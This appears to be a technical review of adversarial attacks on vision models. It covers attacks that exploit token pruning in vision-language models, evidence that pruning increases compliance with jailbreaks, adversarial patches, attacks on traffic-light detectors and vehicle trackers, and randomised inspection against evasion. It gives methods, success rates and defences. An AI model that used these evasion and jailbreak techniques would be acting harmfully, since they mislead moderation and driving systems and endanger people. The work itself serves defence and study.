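An attacker who knows that a model prunes its tokens can either corrupt the tokens that will probably survive or change which ones survive. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) take the first approach in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models under Visual Token Compression*. They point out that existing attacks on the vision encoder target all the tokens, including many that the model will discard, so tests with these attacks can make a pruned model seem more robust than it is. Their attack, CAGE, concentrates on tokens that are likely to survive, and the attacker doesn't need to know the pruning method or how many tokens it keeps.

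CAGE is closer to an ordinary adversarial example than to an attack on token selection. When Li and colleagues tested it on LLaVA, it caused errors on 50% of the images that the model had previously got right with all its tokens, and turning pruning off would not have prevented those errors.

### Changing the ranking

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues designed CAA, an attack that changes how a model ranks the parts of a picture while trying to leave the unpruned model unaffected. It alters only the lowest-ranked parts, raising their scores above those of the parts that matter. A model that keeps all its tokens can shift attention back to the important parts in its later layers, but one that prunes early has already discarded them. CAA also damages the content of the unimportant tokens that take their place, so they are of little use to the model.

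The table shows how accurately models that prune with FastV answer questions from the POPE test about whether a certain object is in a picture. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 32/255 of its range.

| Share of tokens kept | LLaVA, unaltered | LLaVA, attacked | Qwen2.5-VL, unaltered | Qwen2.5-VL, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.2% | 60.5% | 93.3% | 37.9% |
| 40% | 94.0% | 56.2% | 91.7% | 29.4% |
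| 30% | 91.6% | 47.6% | 90.0% | 22.2% |
| 20% | 88.4% | 36.3% | 82.0% | 6.1% |
| 10% | 74.0% | 15.9% | 78.5% | 10.8% |

When the models kept all their tokens, LLaVA still got 90% to 96% of the attacked images right, and Qwen2.5-VL got 82% to 91%. A conventional attack reduced LLaVA's accuracy to about 12% with or without pruning.

The lowest figures are too low for missing evidence alone to explain. If yes-or-no questions were split evenly between the two answers, a model that never received the object would still guess right about half the time. An accuracy of 6% means the attack also pushed the model towards the wrong answer, or most of the questions had the same correct answer.

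These failures are hard to find in testing. A developer who tests a model with all its tokens but deploys it with pruning would miss them. Some systems also prune more when they are busy, so they could misclassify an image under heavy load, and an engineer would be unable to reproduce the error on an idle machine.

### Failures that appear only after pruning

Li and colleagues built an attack, CIRA, to cause such failures. It is designed to reverse the whole token ranking while preserving the content of the displaced tokens, so that a model given all the tokens still answers correctly. They tested it on LLaVA-1.5-7B with three sets of 1,000 image-question pairs, four pruning methods and four limits on the number of tokens kept (192, 128, 64 and 32). The perturbation limit was 4/255, an eighth of the limit in the CAA experiment. The table gives averages over all these tests.

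| Attack | Errors with all tokens | Errors only after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| CAGE | 50.2% | 5.9% |
| CAA | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| CIRA | 6.9% | 20.4% |

Each column counts only images that the model got right under the same conditions before the attack. CIRA caused more failures as pruning became more severe, from 12% with 192 tokens to 29% with 32. PruMerge was the most vulnerable method, with an average failure rate of 32%.

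CAA did far worse here than in its own paper. The smaller perturbation limit probably explains much of this. Li and colleagues also required one altered image to work against four pruning methods, whereas CAA's designers had tailored it to a known one. But CAA caused only about 3% of failures even with FastV, so its strong results seem to depend on larger changes to the image.

Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models*, used a still smaller limit of 2/255. Their attack, FATA, lowers the attention on the 64 tokens that originally received the most, while preserving those tokens' content. LLaVA kept 96.3% of its original accuracy on the attacked images when it used all its tokens, but got 22.1% of the eligible images wrong after pruning.

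Yan and colleagues' measure includes only images that the model got right in three cases: unaltered with all tokens, unaltered after pruning, and attacked with all tokens. This can make an attack that also causes many errors without pruning look more selective than it is. Suppose an attack on 100 images causes 60 errors with all tokens, and 17 of the other 40 images fail after pruning. Li and colleagues' measure gives 17%, while Yan and colleagues' gives 43%. CAGE scored 43% in Yan and colleagues' test, even though the attack left LLaVA with only 37% of its accuracy when no tokens were pruned.

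A comparison of FATA's two parts raises doubts about how much of the damage comes from changing the ranking. With only the part that lowers attention, 32.9% of the eligible images failed, but the unpruned model lost a third of its accuracy. With only the part that preserves content, 14.5% still failed, although this version made no attempt to change the ranking. About two-thirds of FATA's failures may therefore reflect how sensitive pruned models are to almost any small change. This fits the experiment with random noise, and it means that an operator could have a reliability problem without any attacker. (The test also filled the places of discarded tokens with copies of similar ones that had survived, so the results may differ in systems that simply delete them.)

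Both groups report higher failure rates on newer models, but in settings where pruning alone had already reduced accuracy to levels few operators would accept. Yan and colleagues found that 46% of the eligible images failed on Qwen3.5-9B when it kept a ninth or an eighteenth of its tokens. That much pruning had already reduced its accuracy on unaltered images from 90% to 65%. When it kept a third of its tokens, accuracy was 81% on unaltered images and 72% on attacked ones. In Li and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-VL with VisionZip pruning, CIRA caused 50% of failures on questions about text in pictures, but pruning alone had cut accuracy on those questions from 89% to between 34% and 47%. On object questions, where pruning reduced accuracy only slightly, the figure was about 11%.

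### How much the attacker must know

| Attack | Access to the model | Knowledge of the pruning |
|---|---|---|
| CAA | The whole model and the user's question | The layer where it happens and the share of tokens kept |
| CAA, transfer version | A different open model | A rough range |
| CIRA | The vision encoder | A range for the number of tokens kept |
| FATA | The vision encoder | None |

An attack is stronger when the attacker knows the model's exact settings, but it can work without that knowledge. Zhang and colleagues tested CAA with wrong guesses about how many tokens the model kept. The attack still worked well when the model kept fewer tokens than assumed, because most of the remaining tokens were altered ones. It was weaker when the model kept more, because some of the important tokens survived.

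They also made images that altered the ranking at a layer other than the one where the model pruned. They measured the effect of pruning by subtracting the share of its accuracy that a model kept under attack with pruning from the share it kept without pruning. For a model that pruned at layer 2, the difference was 70 percentage points when the attack targeted layer 2 and 41 when it targeted layer 8.

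Lack of access to the model is a bigger obstacle. The transfer version of CAA computes its changes on one open model and applies them to another. Different models rank different parts of a picture lowest, so this version adds its own frame, about 30% of the enlarged image, around the picture. The average gap was 30 points, compared with 48 for the original attack. When images made using LLaVA were given to Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen2.5-VL lost 35% of its accuracy if it kept 30% of its tokens, 66% if it kept 10%, and 14% without pruning.

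The frame is plainly visible, and its pixels can change by any amount. Zhang and colleagues argue that it could pass for a normal margin. That seems optimistic if a person looks at the image, but it may be true for an automated service that nobody watches. A service could crop such frames before it ranks the tokens, though a fixed crop would again give attackers a place to hide evidence.

CIRA and FATA require access to the target's own vision encoder. This is easy to get for LLaVA-1.5, which uses a published CLIP model, but much harder to get for a company's private model. FATA also needed changes to work well on other model families. The experiments targeted only open models, so they provide little evidence about the risk to closed commercial services.

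### Pruning and harmful requests

Pruning can affect a model's safety even if the attacker knows nothing about the pruning. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Token-Pruning-Induced Vulnerabilities in VLMs*, tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on three standard sets of jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. Without pruning, the model complied with 54.0% on average. With six methods that discard the 75% of tokens they rate least important, it complied with 59.8% to 63.2%. When 75% of tokens were discarded at random, it complied with 52.7%, so the increase came from which tokens were discarded, not how many.

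Wang and colleagues explain this by the way attention adds up. Let H be the total weight of the tokens with harmful content before the model scales its attention to add up to 1, and B the weight of the harmless background. The harmful share of the attention on the image is

ρ = H / (H + B).

If H is 1 and B is 3, the share is 25%. Pruning by importance tends to remove the background first. If it removes five-sixths of B and none of H, the share rises to 1/1.5, or 67%. Random pruning reduces H and B by about the same proportion and leaves the share unchanged.

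They tested the explanation by making a pruned model spread its attention more evenly, and compliance fell from 65% to 58%. However, the model's accuracy on ordinary science questions varied between 60% and 69% in the same experiment, so a change in its general ability could explain part of the drop.

Two models that compress the image differently, by blending all the tokens into a few learned summaries, complied less often than the original, at 46.8% and 32.0%. Their developers trained them separately, so differences in training could account for some of the gap.

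Gu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs*, report that pruning visual tokens can make a model safer. Discarding the tokens least aligned with the text raised Qwen2.5-VL's refusal rate on jailbreaks from 20.4% to 33.7%. Discarding the best-aligned tokens instead made the model much less safe.

This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues' result, because Gu and colleagues measure alignment by attention from the text, so their method drops the tokens with the least attention, much as FastV does. The main difference is the depth of pruning. FastV prunes after layer 2, while Gu and colleagues got their best results on one jailbreak test at layers 13 to 17 of 28, where the text tokens have already absorbed information from the picture. The two studies also used different models and safety measures, so it is too early to say whether pruning by importance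 is safe in general. Even after the improvement, Qwen2.5-VL refused only about a third of the jailbreaks.

### Defences and what they cost

An operator could try to remove the manipulated parts of an image before the model ranks its tokens. Zhang and colleagues tested this against CAA, which had reduced a pruned model's accuracy from 84% to 34%. Removing the regions that the model ranked highest raised accuracy on attacked images to 67% but lowered it on unaltered images to 66%, since those regions usually contain the evidence the model needs. Removing the regions that a second model ranked lowest left accuracy at 81% on unaltered images but raised it to only 40% on attacked ones. Removing random regions gave similar results, at 82% and 40%.

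Li and colleagues tried to make the ranking more stable. Their defence shifts the picture by a few pixels to make four views, ranks the tokens in each view and keeps those with the highest average rank. Tokens that matter tend to rank high in several views, while most tokens that CIRA promotes rank high in only one. With VisionZip pruning, the defence reduced the failures caused by CIRA from 18.2% to 3.4%.

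An adaptive attack that took all four views into account raised the failure rate to 12.7%, compared with 17.0% for the same attack without the defence. The defence therefore prevents only about a quarter of the failures when the attacker knows about it. It also requires the vision encoder to process four views instead of one, but it doesn't add to the language model's work, which pruning is meant to reduce.

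Safety-Aware Pruning, Wang and colleagues' defence against jailbreaks, restores some of the background. It identifies tokens that receive a lot of attention and look harmful, replaces the least important of the kept tokens with randomly chosen discarded ones, and shifts attention from the harmful tokens to the restored ones. Across five pruning methods, it reduced compliance from 60–63% to 45–50%, below the unpruned model's level. Most of the benefit came from shifting attention. In one test, restoring tokens reduced compliance only from 65.9% to 63.9%, while shifting attention alone reduced it to 53.6%.

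This defence adds little processing time, which rose from 55.9 to 57.2 milliseconds, compared with 94.3 without pruning and 160.1 for a pruned model with a separate safety filter. Average performance on ordinary tasks changed by about 2% at most. But the model still complied with nearly half of the harmful requests, and Wang and colleagues assumed that the attacker didn't know about the pruning or the defence. Combining the defence with the separate filter worked better than either alone, but lost the time that pruning had saved.

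Yan and colleagues tested three detectors on FATA's images, with each set to raise false alarms on 5% of harmless images. One that checks whether a model's answers change when the image is slightly simplified caught 2.4% of FATA's images, which is worse than flagging 5% of images at random. One that searches for unusual values in the encoder caught 13.4%, and one that follows the model's internal activity through several stages caught 49.7%. The last detector had an advantage because it was given examples from a simpler version of the same attack. A false-alarm rate of 5% would also be too high for a busy service.

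The most direct way to detect images that cause errors only after pruning is to run the model with and without pruning and compare the answers. Doing this for every image would cancel the savings from pruning, but operators could check a sample, and developers could run the comparison before release. Li and colleagues and Yan and colleagues both recommend testing the two versions together.

Random pruning would remove the ranking that these attacks manipulate. In Wang and colleagues' tests, randomly discarding three-quarters of the model's tokens lowered its average score on ordinary tasks only from 64.5 to 63.0. However, an average can hide the loss of small details. If the decisive evidence is in a single token, the model will discard that token 75% of the time, even without an attack.

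## Adversarial patches: small areas that decide the verdict

An attacker who cannot hide evidence outside the inspected region or move the region can still place an adversarial patch inside it. The classifier usually still receives most of the evidence for the right answer but gives a wrong one. A predictable inspection rule helps this attacker too, because the attacker can tell where a patch will affect the result. If a system crops a 1920 × 1080 frame to its middle square before shrinking it, a patch that fills 5% of the classifier's input covers only 2.8% of the frame.

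### Optimising a patch for unknown scenes

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, wanted a sticker that would work in scenes they had never photographed. They pasted a patch into a random training image, at a random position, rotation and size. They then used the gradient to change the patch's pixels so that the wrong class became more likely, and repeated this with new images and positions. In symbols, they looked for the patch

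p̂ = argmaxₚ E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ],

where ŷ is the class the attacker wants, A pastes patch p into image x at location l after the rotation and scaling t, and E is the average over random choices of x, l and t. The logarithm makes failures count most. An image on which the wrong class has a probability of 0.001 contributes −6.9 to the average, while one with a probability of 0.9 contributes only −0.1, so the optimisation concentrates on the cases where the patch doesn't work yet.

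Researchers call this method expectation over transformation. Athalye and colleagues had used it shortly before to make a 3D-printed turtle that a network classified as a rifle from many angles. It also works against systems that randomly crop or rescale their input, if the attacker can simulate that step during optimisation.

In the best-known demonstration, the network VGG16 classified a photograph of a banana and a notebook on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. After Brown and colleagues put a printed sticker on the table, it classified the new scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence. They also pasted patches at random positions into 400 test images for each patch size. The optimised patches fooled networks far more often than a picture of a real toaster did, even when the tested network had not been used to optimise them.

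A patch that has to work on any image and in any position needs more space than one made for a single image and position. Brown and colleagues' printed sticker had some effect on a phone app they had not used in the optimisation, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. They also advised keeping it within 20 degrees of upright. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) applies a similar objective to CLIP models and also optimises the patch's shape and position, with a penalty for size.

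### How a small area outweighs the rest

Brown and colleagues attribute the effect to how classifiers learn. A training photograph may show several things but has only one correct label, so the network learns to classify the image by whatever is most salient. A patch can be more salient to the network than any real object.

Xiang and Mittal, in the original PatchGuard study of 2020, examined what happens inside the network. ResNet-50 divides a 224 × 224 image into a 7 × 7 grid and computes a score for every class at each of the 49 places. The final score for class k is the average,

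zₖ = (1/49) · [zₖ(1) + zₖ(2) + … + zₖ(49)].

Each place draws on an area of up to 483 × 483 pixels, which is larger than the image itself. The pixels near the centre of that area matter most, but a small patch can still affect many places. In a test with 5,000 ImageNet photographs, a patch covering 3% of the pixels raised the share of places that favoured a wrong class from 60% to 84%, and the final answer was wrong for 99.9% of the images.

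The 60% is for unaltered photographs, which ResNet-50 mostly classifies correctly. The network can be right overall even when most places are wrong, because a few high scores can outweigh many low ones. A patch exploits the same property. If the correct class leads the attacker's class by 5 points on average and the patch controls 12 of the 49 places, the patch has to shift the difference by 5 × 49/12, or about 20 points, at each of those places. An ordinary average allows shifts this large, and Xiang and Mittal found that patches produced extremely large scores for the wrong class. The masking defences described in a later section limit how many places a patch can reach and how much each can contribute.

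### Adding false evidence and covering real evidence

A patch can also cause an error by covering the features that the classifier relies on. Any opaque square can do this if it lies on the object, but the attacker has little control over which wrong class the classifier outputs. A patch that adds evidence for another class can lie beside the object and produce the class the attacker chose, but the attacker has to optimise its pattern.

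A control patch with random content helps to separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering part of the image. *TAPDreamer* (2026) reports such a comparison for FastWAM, a model that controls a robot. With an optimised patch covering 3.96% of the image, the robot completed 3.85% of its tasks. With a random patch of the same size in the same place, it completed 89.25%, so almost all of the damage came from the pattern.

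The balance between the two effects can change with patch size. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on hidden triggers in neural networks, describes patches against models that classify traffic signs. Large patches in the top right corner of the image worked consistently, because the models treated them as the main sign. Small patches there typically succeeded less than 20% of the time. Small patches on the sign itself did better on average, though this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from covering the sign.

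A patch can change the network's answer without standing out on a heatmap of what influenced it. *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (2018) describes patches optimised both to raise the score of a wrong class and to keep the heatmap dark where the patch lies. A defence based on finding the brightest spot on a heatmap can therefore miss the cause of the error.

### Testing thousands of positions

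Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, measured how much a patch's position matters. For their dataset, PatchMap, they moved existing patches across 224 × 224-pixel ImageNet photographs in steps of two pixels, which gives 112 × 112 = 12,544 positions. At each position they recorded ResNet-50's prediction and confidence. The patches were squares with sides of 50, 25 and 10 pixels, which cover 5.0%, 1.2% and 0.2% of the image.

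They also tested a quick way to choose a position without access to the classifier. A separate segmentation model labels each pixel as object or background, and the patch goes where it covers as much of the object as possible. They compared this with a random position and the best of four preset offsets from the centre. The table gives attack success rates against ResNet-50 for a patch optimised so that the network classifies it as a plate. The last column gives the share of images for which at least one position caused an error.

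| Side of patch | Share of image | Preset offset | Random | Guided by segmentation | At least one position works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pixels | 5.0% | 32% | 39% | 46% | 84% |
| 25 pixels | 1.2% | 15% | 19% | 21% | 79% |
| 10 pixels | 0.2% | not given | not given | not given | 69% |

Guided placement beat random placement, but it closed only 7 of the 45 percentage points between random placement and the best position for the largest patch, and 2 of 60 for the middle one. The object's outline shows roughly where a patch will do damage, but the most vulnerable spots cover only part of the object. For example, a patch on a dog's head does more damage than one on its back.

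For the smallest patch, Kimhi and colleagues report success rates of 27% with guided placement, 18% with random placement and 14% with a preset offset. These figures are for ResNet-18, a smaller network, and are probably approximate because the side lengths listed for that experiment are 5, 15, 25 and 50 pixels. The paper also says the 10-pixel square covers "barely 2%" of the image, but the correct figure is about 0.2%.

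Adversarial training helped only a little against the largest plate patch. Against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the patch succeeded 39% of the time with guided placement, 36% with random placement and 31% with a preset offset.

In the detailed results of the journal version of *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025), guided placement raises success rates by an average of 4.0 percentage points over random placement and 8.5 points over preset offsets, across all 31 combinations of network, patch and size. These gains are smaller than the 8 to 13 points claimed in the paper's summary.

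The size of the dataset is unclear too. The preprint describes a sweep of 50,000 images with ten patches, which would require about 19 billion classifications, but reports only about 110 million. The journal version repeats this description in one place and elsewhere gives 2,000 images and two patches. The smaller numbers are almost certainly right, because 2,000 images, two patches and three sizes give 150.5 million combinations, and excluding positions where the patch would extend beyond the frame leaves about 118 million, close to the reported number.

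### What a fixed position leaves out

Many robustness tests put the patch in one corner or in the centre. PatchMap suggests that such a test can greatly understate the risk. A tester using the preset offset would conclude that the large patch fools ResNet-50 on about a third of images, when some position works on more than four-fifths. The two figures come from different sets of images, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

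The relevant figure depends on the attacker. Someone who uploads a file controls the position of every pixel and may be able to try many versions. The result for random positions is more relevant to an attacker who puts a sticker on a wall, because they cannot control where it will appear in a passing camera's picture. The highest figures should also be treated with some caution because Kimhi and colleagues do not report a comparison with a plain square. With 12,544 attempts per image, some errors may come from the patch covering a decisive detail or from images that the network had barely classified correctly.

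Moving an existing patch does not test a new position fairly either, because a patch optimised for that position may still work. In *TAPDreamer*'s experiments, a patch optimised for the upper left corner stopped FastWAM from completing any task. When the researchers copied it unchanged to the other corners, the robot completed 93.5% to 95% of its tasks, about as many as with a random patch. After they optimised the patch again for each corner, the robot completed none.

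Patches can also be tied to an object instead of a place in the picture. In *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026), FastWAM completed 76% to 85% of its tasks when a patch lay at one of three fixed places on the table, but 35% when the same patch was in a position linked to the object the robot had to handle. Viewpoint also matters for physical patches. *AdvScene* (2026) proposes rebuilding a photographed scene in 3D so testers can view one fixed patch from many angles and distances instead of relying on a single favourable picture.

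### Patches that look like part of the picture

Most patches from the early studies are brightly coloured and easy to spot. In *IAP*, Dutta and Zhang (2025) designed a patch that people would not notice. Their method selects a part of the image that influences the classifier's output and has enough texture to hide changes. It then alters the brightness of the pixels there while keeping their basic colour, with a penalty for changes that people would easily see.

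The patch measures 84 × 84 pixels, or 14% of the image, and the attacker needs full knowledge of the network. On ImageNet, it made four networks classify images as "toaster" in 99.1% to 99.6% of cases. Dutta and Zhang also showed pairs of original and altered images to 28 people with a background in machine learning, who picked out the altered image in 4.2% of the pairs. They picked it out in 94.5% of the pairs for MPGD, a simpler attack that limits how much each pixel in the patch can change. A moderator would probably do even worse, since people rarely have the original for comparison.

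Dutta and Zhang then ran the altered images through six defences that try to find a patch and remove or repair it. The table gives the share of images that ResNet-50 still classified as a toaster afterwards.

| Defence | Brown and colleagues' patch | MPGD | IAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jedi | 46.8% | 68.2% | 78.6% |
| Jujutsu | 0.0% | 95.1% | 99.8% |
| SAC | 2.7% | 11.6% | 100% |
| DW | 1.4% | 79.0% | 89.8% |
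| DIFFender | 35.5% | 95.7% | 99.8% |
| DiffPAD | 33.2% | 92.1% | 98.6% |

These defences mostly look for areas that stand out, because that is what the early patches did. The attack did not have to target any particular defence: Dutta and Zhang made the images in advance, using only the undefended network. The results for MPGD also show that a patch can be obvious to people and still get past most of the detectors. (The table counts only the answer "toaster", so it does not show how often a defence restored the correct label.)

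Heatmaps were not much help in finding the patch. The heatmap's most influential point lay outside the patch in about 70% of cases, compared with 86% for a random point and a patch of this size. This fits poorly with the idea that patches always work by attracting the network's attention.

IAP has limits as an attack on deployed systems. The attacker has to compute a new patch for each image, which took about 19 seconds on average for one large network, and smaller patches work less well. Printed patches still succeeded 70% of the time in a small physical test. Defences that don't depend on recognising the patch avoid the weakness shown in the table, and a later section examines some that come with guarantees.

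### Patches next to traffic lights

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds in a picture and labels it. A patch can make the detector miss an object, report one that isn't there, or give a real object the wrong label. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) reports that a printed patch from 2019 reduced a person detector's average precision from 100% to 25.5%. Average precision is a combined measure of missed people and false alarms. Position mattered here too, because the patch had to be in front of the person's torso.

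A patch can change how a detector labels something next to it, although Brown and colleagues expected a toaster patch to make a detector report a toaster without affecting the rest of the picture. In *Fool the Stoplight*, Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025) placed patches below traffic lights, where a poster might hang, to make detectors report a red light as green. They optimised the patches with full knowledge of the detectors and report success on four sets of road images, though they give examples instead of success rates.

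Printed patches were less reliable than digital ones. One patch had made the detector report a red light as green on a computer. When it was printed and tested with a mobile traffic light of the kind used at roadworks, the detector missed the red light but did not report a green one.

The researchers also tested printed patches on an automated Audi Q5 in a closed test area. The car's software runs detectors on two camera streams and combines their results over time with a detailed map. This combination stopped several kinds of attack. The software ignored lights that did not match the map, and it treated a missing light as "unknown" instead of assuming the road was clear. When several lights applied to the car, attacking one failed because the software relied on the others.

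At junctions with a single light, the result depended on the weather and the distance. The patch only slightly lowered the software's confidence under a clear sky, but under cloud it sometimes made the software classify red as green, and the car drove on without slowing. Closer to the light, the classification switched back and forth, so the car alternated between driving on and braking hard. Within two metres the software always recognised the red light, but by then the car could only stop beyond the line. Pavlitska and colleagues give the test distances as 1 to 7 metres but say the most reliable errors occurred further away, so the range over which the attack works is uncertain.

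### Why evidence from several frames makes evasion harder

Driving software usually uses a tracker to follow each object from frame to frame. The tracker matches new detections with predicted positions and ignores short gaps and isolated false alarms. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) gives the recommended settings for a camera with 30 frames a second, which are to start tracking an object after 6 frames with a detection and drop it after 60 frames without one. With these settings, an attacker has to fool the detector for two seconds without a break to erase a tracked object.

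If an attack succeeds on each frame with probability q, and the frames are independent, it succeeds on 60 in a row with probability q⁶⁰. This is 0.2% for q = 90% and 30% for q = 98%. Real frames are not independent, since a patch that works from one angle will probably work in the next frame, but a single correct detection restarts the count.

Some commercial cars remember objects for much longer. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, showed signs to four popular car models for one to three seconds and then hid them. Three of the models still remembered the sign a minute later and forgot it only after driving past its position. If there are n moments at which such a car could detect the sign, and an attack hides it at moment i with probability qᵢ, then the whole attack succeeds with probability

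q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ,

again assuming independence. With five moments and an 80% chance at each, this is 33%. Memory has the opposite effect on an attack that makes a false sign appear, because one success is enough. With the same numbers, that attack would succeed 99.97% of the time.

Wang and colleagues also tested three published sign-hiding attacks on the four cars. Of the 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 failed in all three attempts and two succeeded in all three. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for attacks on networks the attacker had not studied.

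Memory cannot explain most of this difference, because the one car without long-term memory resisted every attack and both successful attacks were against a car that had it. The attacks probably failed mainly because the researchers had to optimise the patches on other networks, since the cars' own software is secret. The test was small, and speeds were at most 5 miles an hour.

### Misleading the tracker

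An attacker can also exploit the tracker's tolerance for errors. Jia and colleagues describe an attack that shifts the detected box of a car slightly to one side for a frame or two. The shift is small enough for the tracker to still match the box to the car, so it calculates that the car is moving sideways. It then predicts the wrong position and may fail to match the car when correct detections return. The false track can last for up to 60 frames, and the real car goes untracked for about 6.

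In their experiments, this took two or three frames on average. With three frames, it worked nearly every time, while attacks that only hid the car worked at most 25% of the time. But Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *ControlLoc* that the earlier evaluation positioned the false boxes by hand. When they reproduced the method with actual patches, it succeeded 21% of the time on recorded video and never on the road.

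Ma and colleagues' own attack first searches for the best place for the patch on the back of the vehicle, then optimises its content. They tested it on recorded video with four detectors and four trackers, and counted an attack as successful when the tracker could no longer match the real vehicle with any existing track. The average success rate was 98.1%, and the attack needed 2.8 frames on average. Choosing the position gave a success rate of 85%, compared with 20% for random positions on the back of the vehicle.

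The pattern has to change between frames, so for a physical test they showed the patch on a screen mounted on a car. They filmed the car from another vehicle under 72 combinations of angle, light and background, and ran the videos through the detector and tracker from Baidu's Apollo software. The attack succeeded in 79% of the videos.

They then fed the false movements into Apollo in a driving simulator to see how it would respond. The detailed results give a collision rate of 72.1% and a needless emergency stop rate of 82.9%. The paper's summary gives 72.5% and 96.3%, and the paper does not explain the difference. Both sets of figures are for an attacker who knows the detector's weights, and Ma and colleagues did not test any commercial car.

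Checking whether an object moves plausibly did little to stop the attack, because the false track moves like an ordinary car. One such defence failed 98.8% of the time. Relying mainly on LiDAR (laser scanning) instead of the camera helped more, and Apollo could then often correct the error.

Ma and colleagues also suggest stricter rules for tracks that no longer match any detection. Dropping such tracks sooner would remove false ones faster but make simple hiding attacks easier. If the tracker dropped an object after 10 missed frames instead of 60, an attack that fools the detector on 90% of frames would have a 35% chance of fooling it for the required 10 frames in a row, compared with 0.2% for 60.

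## Choosing the inspected region at random

An attacker who can predict the inspected region knows where to hide evidence and where a patch will do the most damage. An operator can prevent this prediction by choosing the region at random for each image. How much that helps depends on how many attempts the attacker gets and on whether they hide evidence or alter the pixels that the classifier reads.

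### A game with nine cells

In a simple example, a picture is divided into nine equal cells, and the classifier has time to examine three of them. The attacker puts forbidden material in one cell, and the classifier always recognises the material if it examines that cell. If the operator always chooses the same three cells and the attacker knows which, the attacker uses one of the other six and always avoids detection. If the operator chooses three cells at random, with every set of three equally likely, the classifier has a one-in-three chance of detecting the material, whichever cell the attacker uses.

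Larger material is easier to find. There are 84 ways to choose three cells out of nine, and 35 of them avoid two given cells, so the operator finds material that fills two cells with probability 1 − 35/84 = 58.3%. In general, if the operator examines k of N cells and the material fills m,

Pr(found) = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. This assumes that one of the cells is enough for recognition. If the classifier needs both halves of an object, only 7 of the 84 draws will do, and the probability drops to 8.3%.

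No way of drawing three of the nine cells does better against material in a single cell than drawing them uniformly at random. Let cᵢ be the probability that the operator's method includes cell i. The method always picks three cells, so the nine probabilities add up to 3 and average 1/3. At least one cell must therefore have a probability of 1/3 or less, and an attacker who knows the method will use that cell. Uniform choice gives every cell a probability of exactly 1/3, so knowing the method doesn't help the attacker choose a cell.

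Examining every cell equally often is not enough when the material fills several cells. An operator who examines a random row of the grid covers each cell a third of the time, but finds material that fills two cells of one row only a third of the time, compared with 58.3% for three cells chosen at random. Knowing the material's shape can also help the operator. If it must fill two cells that share a side, one of them is always the middle cell of an outer edge, so examining a random three of those four middle cells finds the material 75% of the time. However, this method never examines the corners, so it always misses material that fits inside one.

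Uniform choice is also wrong when some cells are worth more to the attacker, for instance because viewers look at the centre first. If material in cell i brings the attacker vᵢ when it gets through, the expected gain is vᵢ(1 − cᵢ), and the operator wants the largest of these nine numbers to be as small as possible. The solution is

cᵢ = 1 − t/vᵢ for every cell worth more than t, and 0 for the rest,

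with t set so that the probabilities add up to 3. Suppose the centre is worth 4 and every other cell 1. Then t is 0.73, and the operator should examine the centre 82% of the time and each other cell 27% of the time. The attacker can expect to gain 0.73 anywhere. With uniform choice, the attacker could expect 4 × 2/3 = 2.67 from the centre. In practice the operator has to guess these values, and a cell that looks worthless to the operator but not to the attacker becomes a fixed hiding place.

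### Repeated attempts

These odds are for a single submission. If the system draws new cells every time, an attacker who submits the same picture five times gets through at least once with probability 1 − (1/3)⁵ = 99.6%. Even if the system examines eight of the nine cells, at least one of the five submissions gets through 45% of the time. To keep that figure below 5%, the operator would have to find the material in 99% of submissions.

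An attacker can resubmit the same image to a randomised classifier until it is misclassified. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the Nag Factor, after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. The attacker needs only the final label, not gradients or scores. If a randomised classifier labels an image correctly with probability p, it does so N times in a row with probability pᴺ, which shrinks as N grows. A deterministic classifier gives the same answer every time, so the attacker gains nothing by resubmitting the same file.

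Researchers tested the effect of repeated attempts on randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. Using small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, they compared it with a version that adds the same noise patterns every time. The random version became less accurate as the number of attempts grew, even with 100 copies per vote, while the fixed version's accuracy did not change.

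Lucas and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid randomness where they can, but this advice does not carry over directly to inspected regions. A classifier with fixed noise still receives the whole picture, while one with a fixed region does not, so an attacker who knows the region needs only one attempt. The operator therefore has to keep the draw secret and prevent the attacker from getting another draw.

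The system can compute the random draw of cells from the picture and a secret key, so that the same file always gets the same cells. Changing a single pixel would produce a new draw, unless the system replaces the exact picture in this calculation with a fingerprint that stays the same after small changes. The system can also reject near-duplicates of anything it has already caught. The table gives the attacker's chance of getting through at least once in five attempts, for material that fills one cell.

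| What the system does | Same file each time | File slightly altered each time | Material moved to another cell each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws new cells for every submission | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Fixes the draw for each exact file | 66.7% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Fixes the draw for each group of near-duplicates | 66.7% | 66.7% | 100% |
| Rejects near-duplicates of anything it has caught | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

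Fixing the draw for near-duplicates backfires against an attacker who moves the material to a different cell each time. The system inspects only three cells, so the attacker must succeed by the fourth attempt. Rejecting near-duplicates prevents this, but only while the fingerprint matches them. The attacker can paste the material onto a new background, which brings the odds back to 99.6%. Rejection can also hurt other users. If someone adds forbidden material to a popular photograph and the system catches it, the system may then refuse the harmless original.

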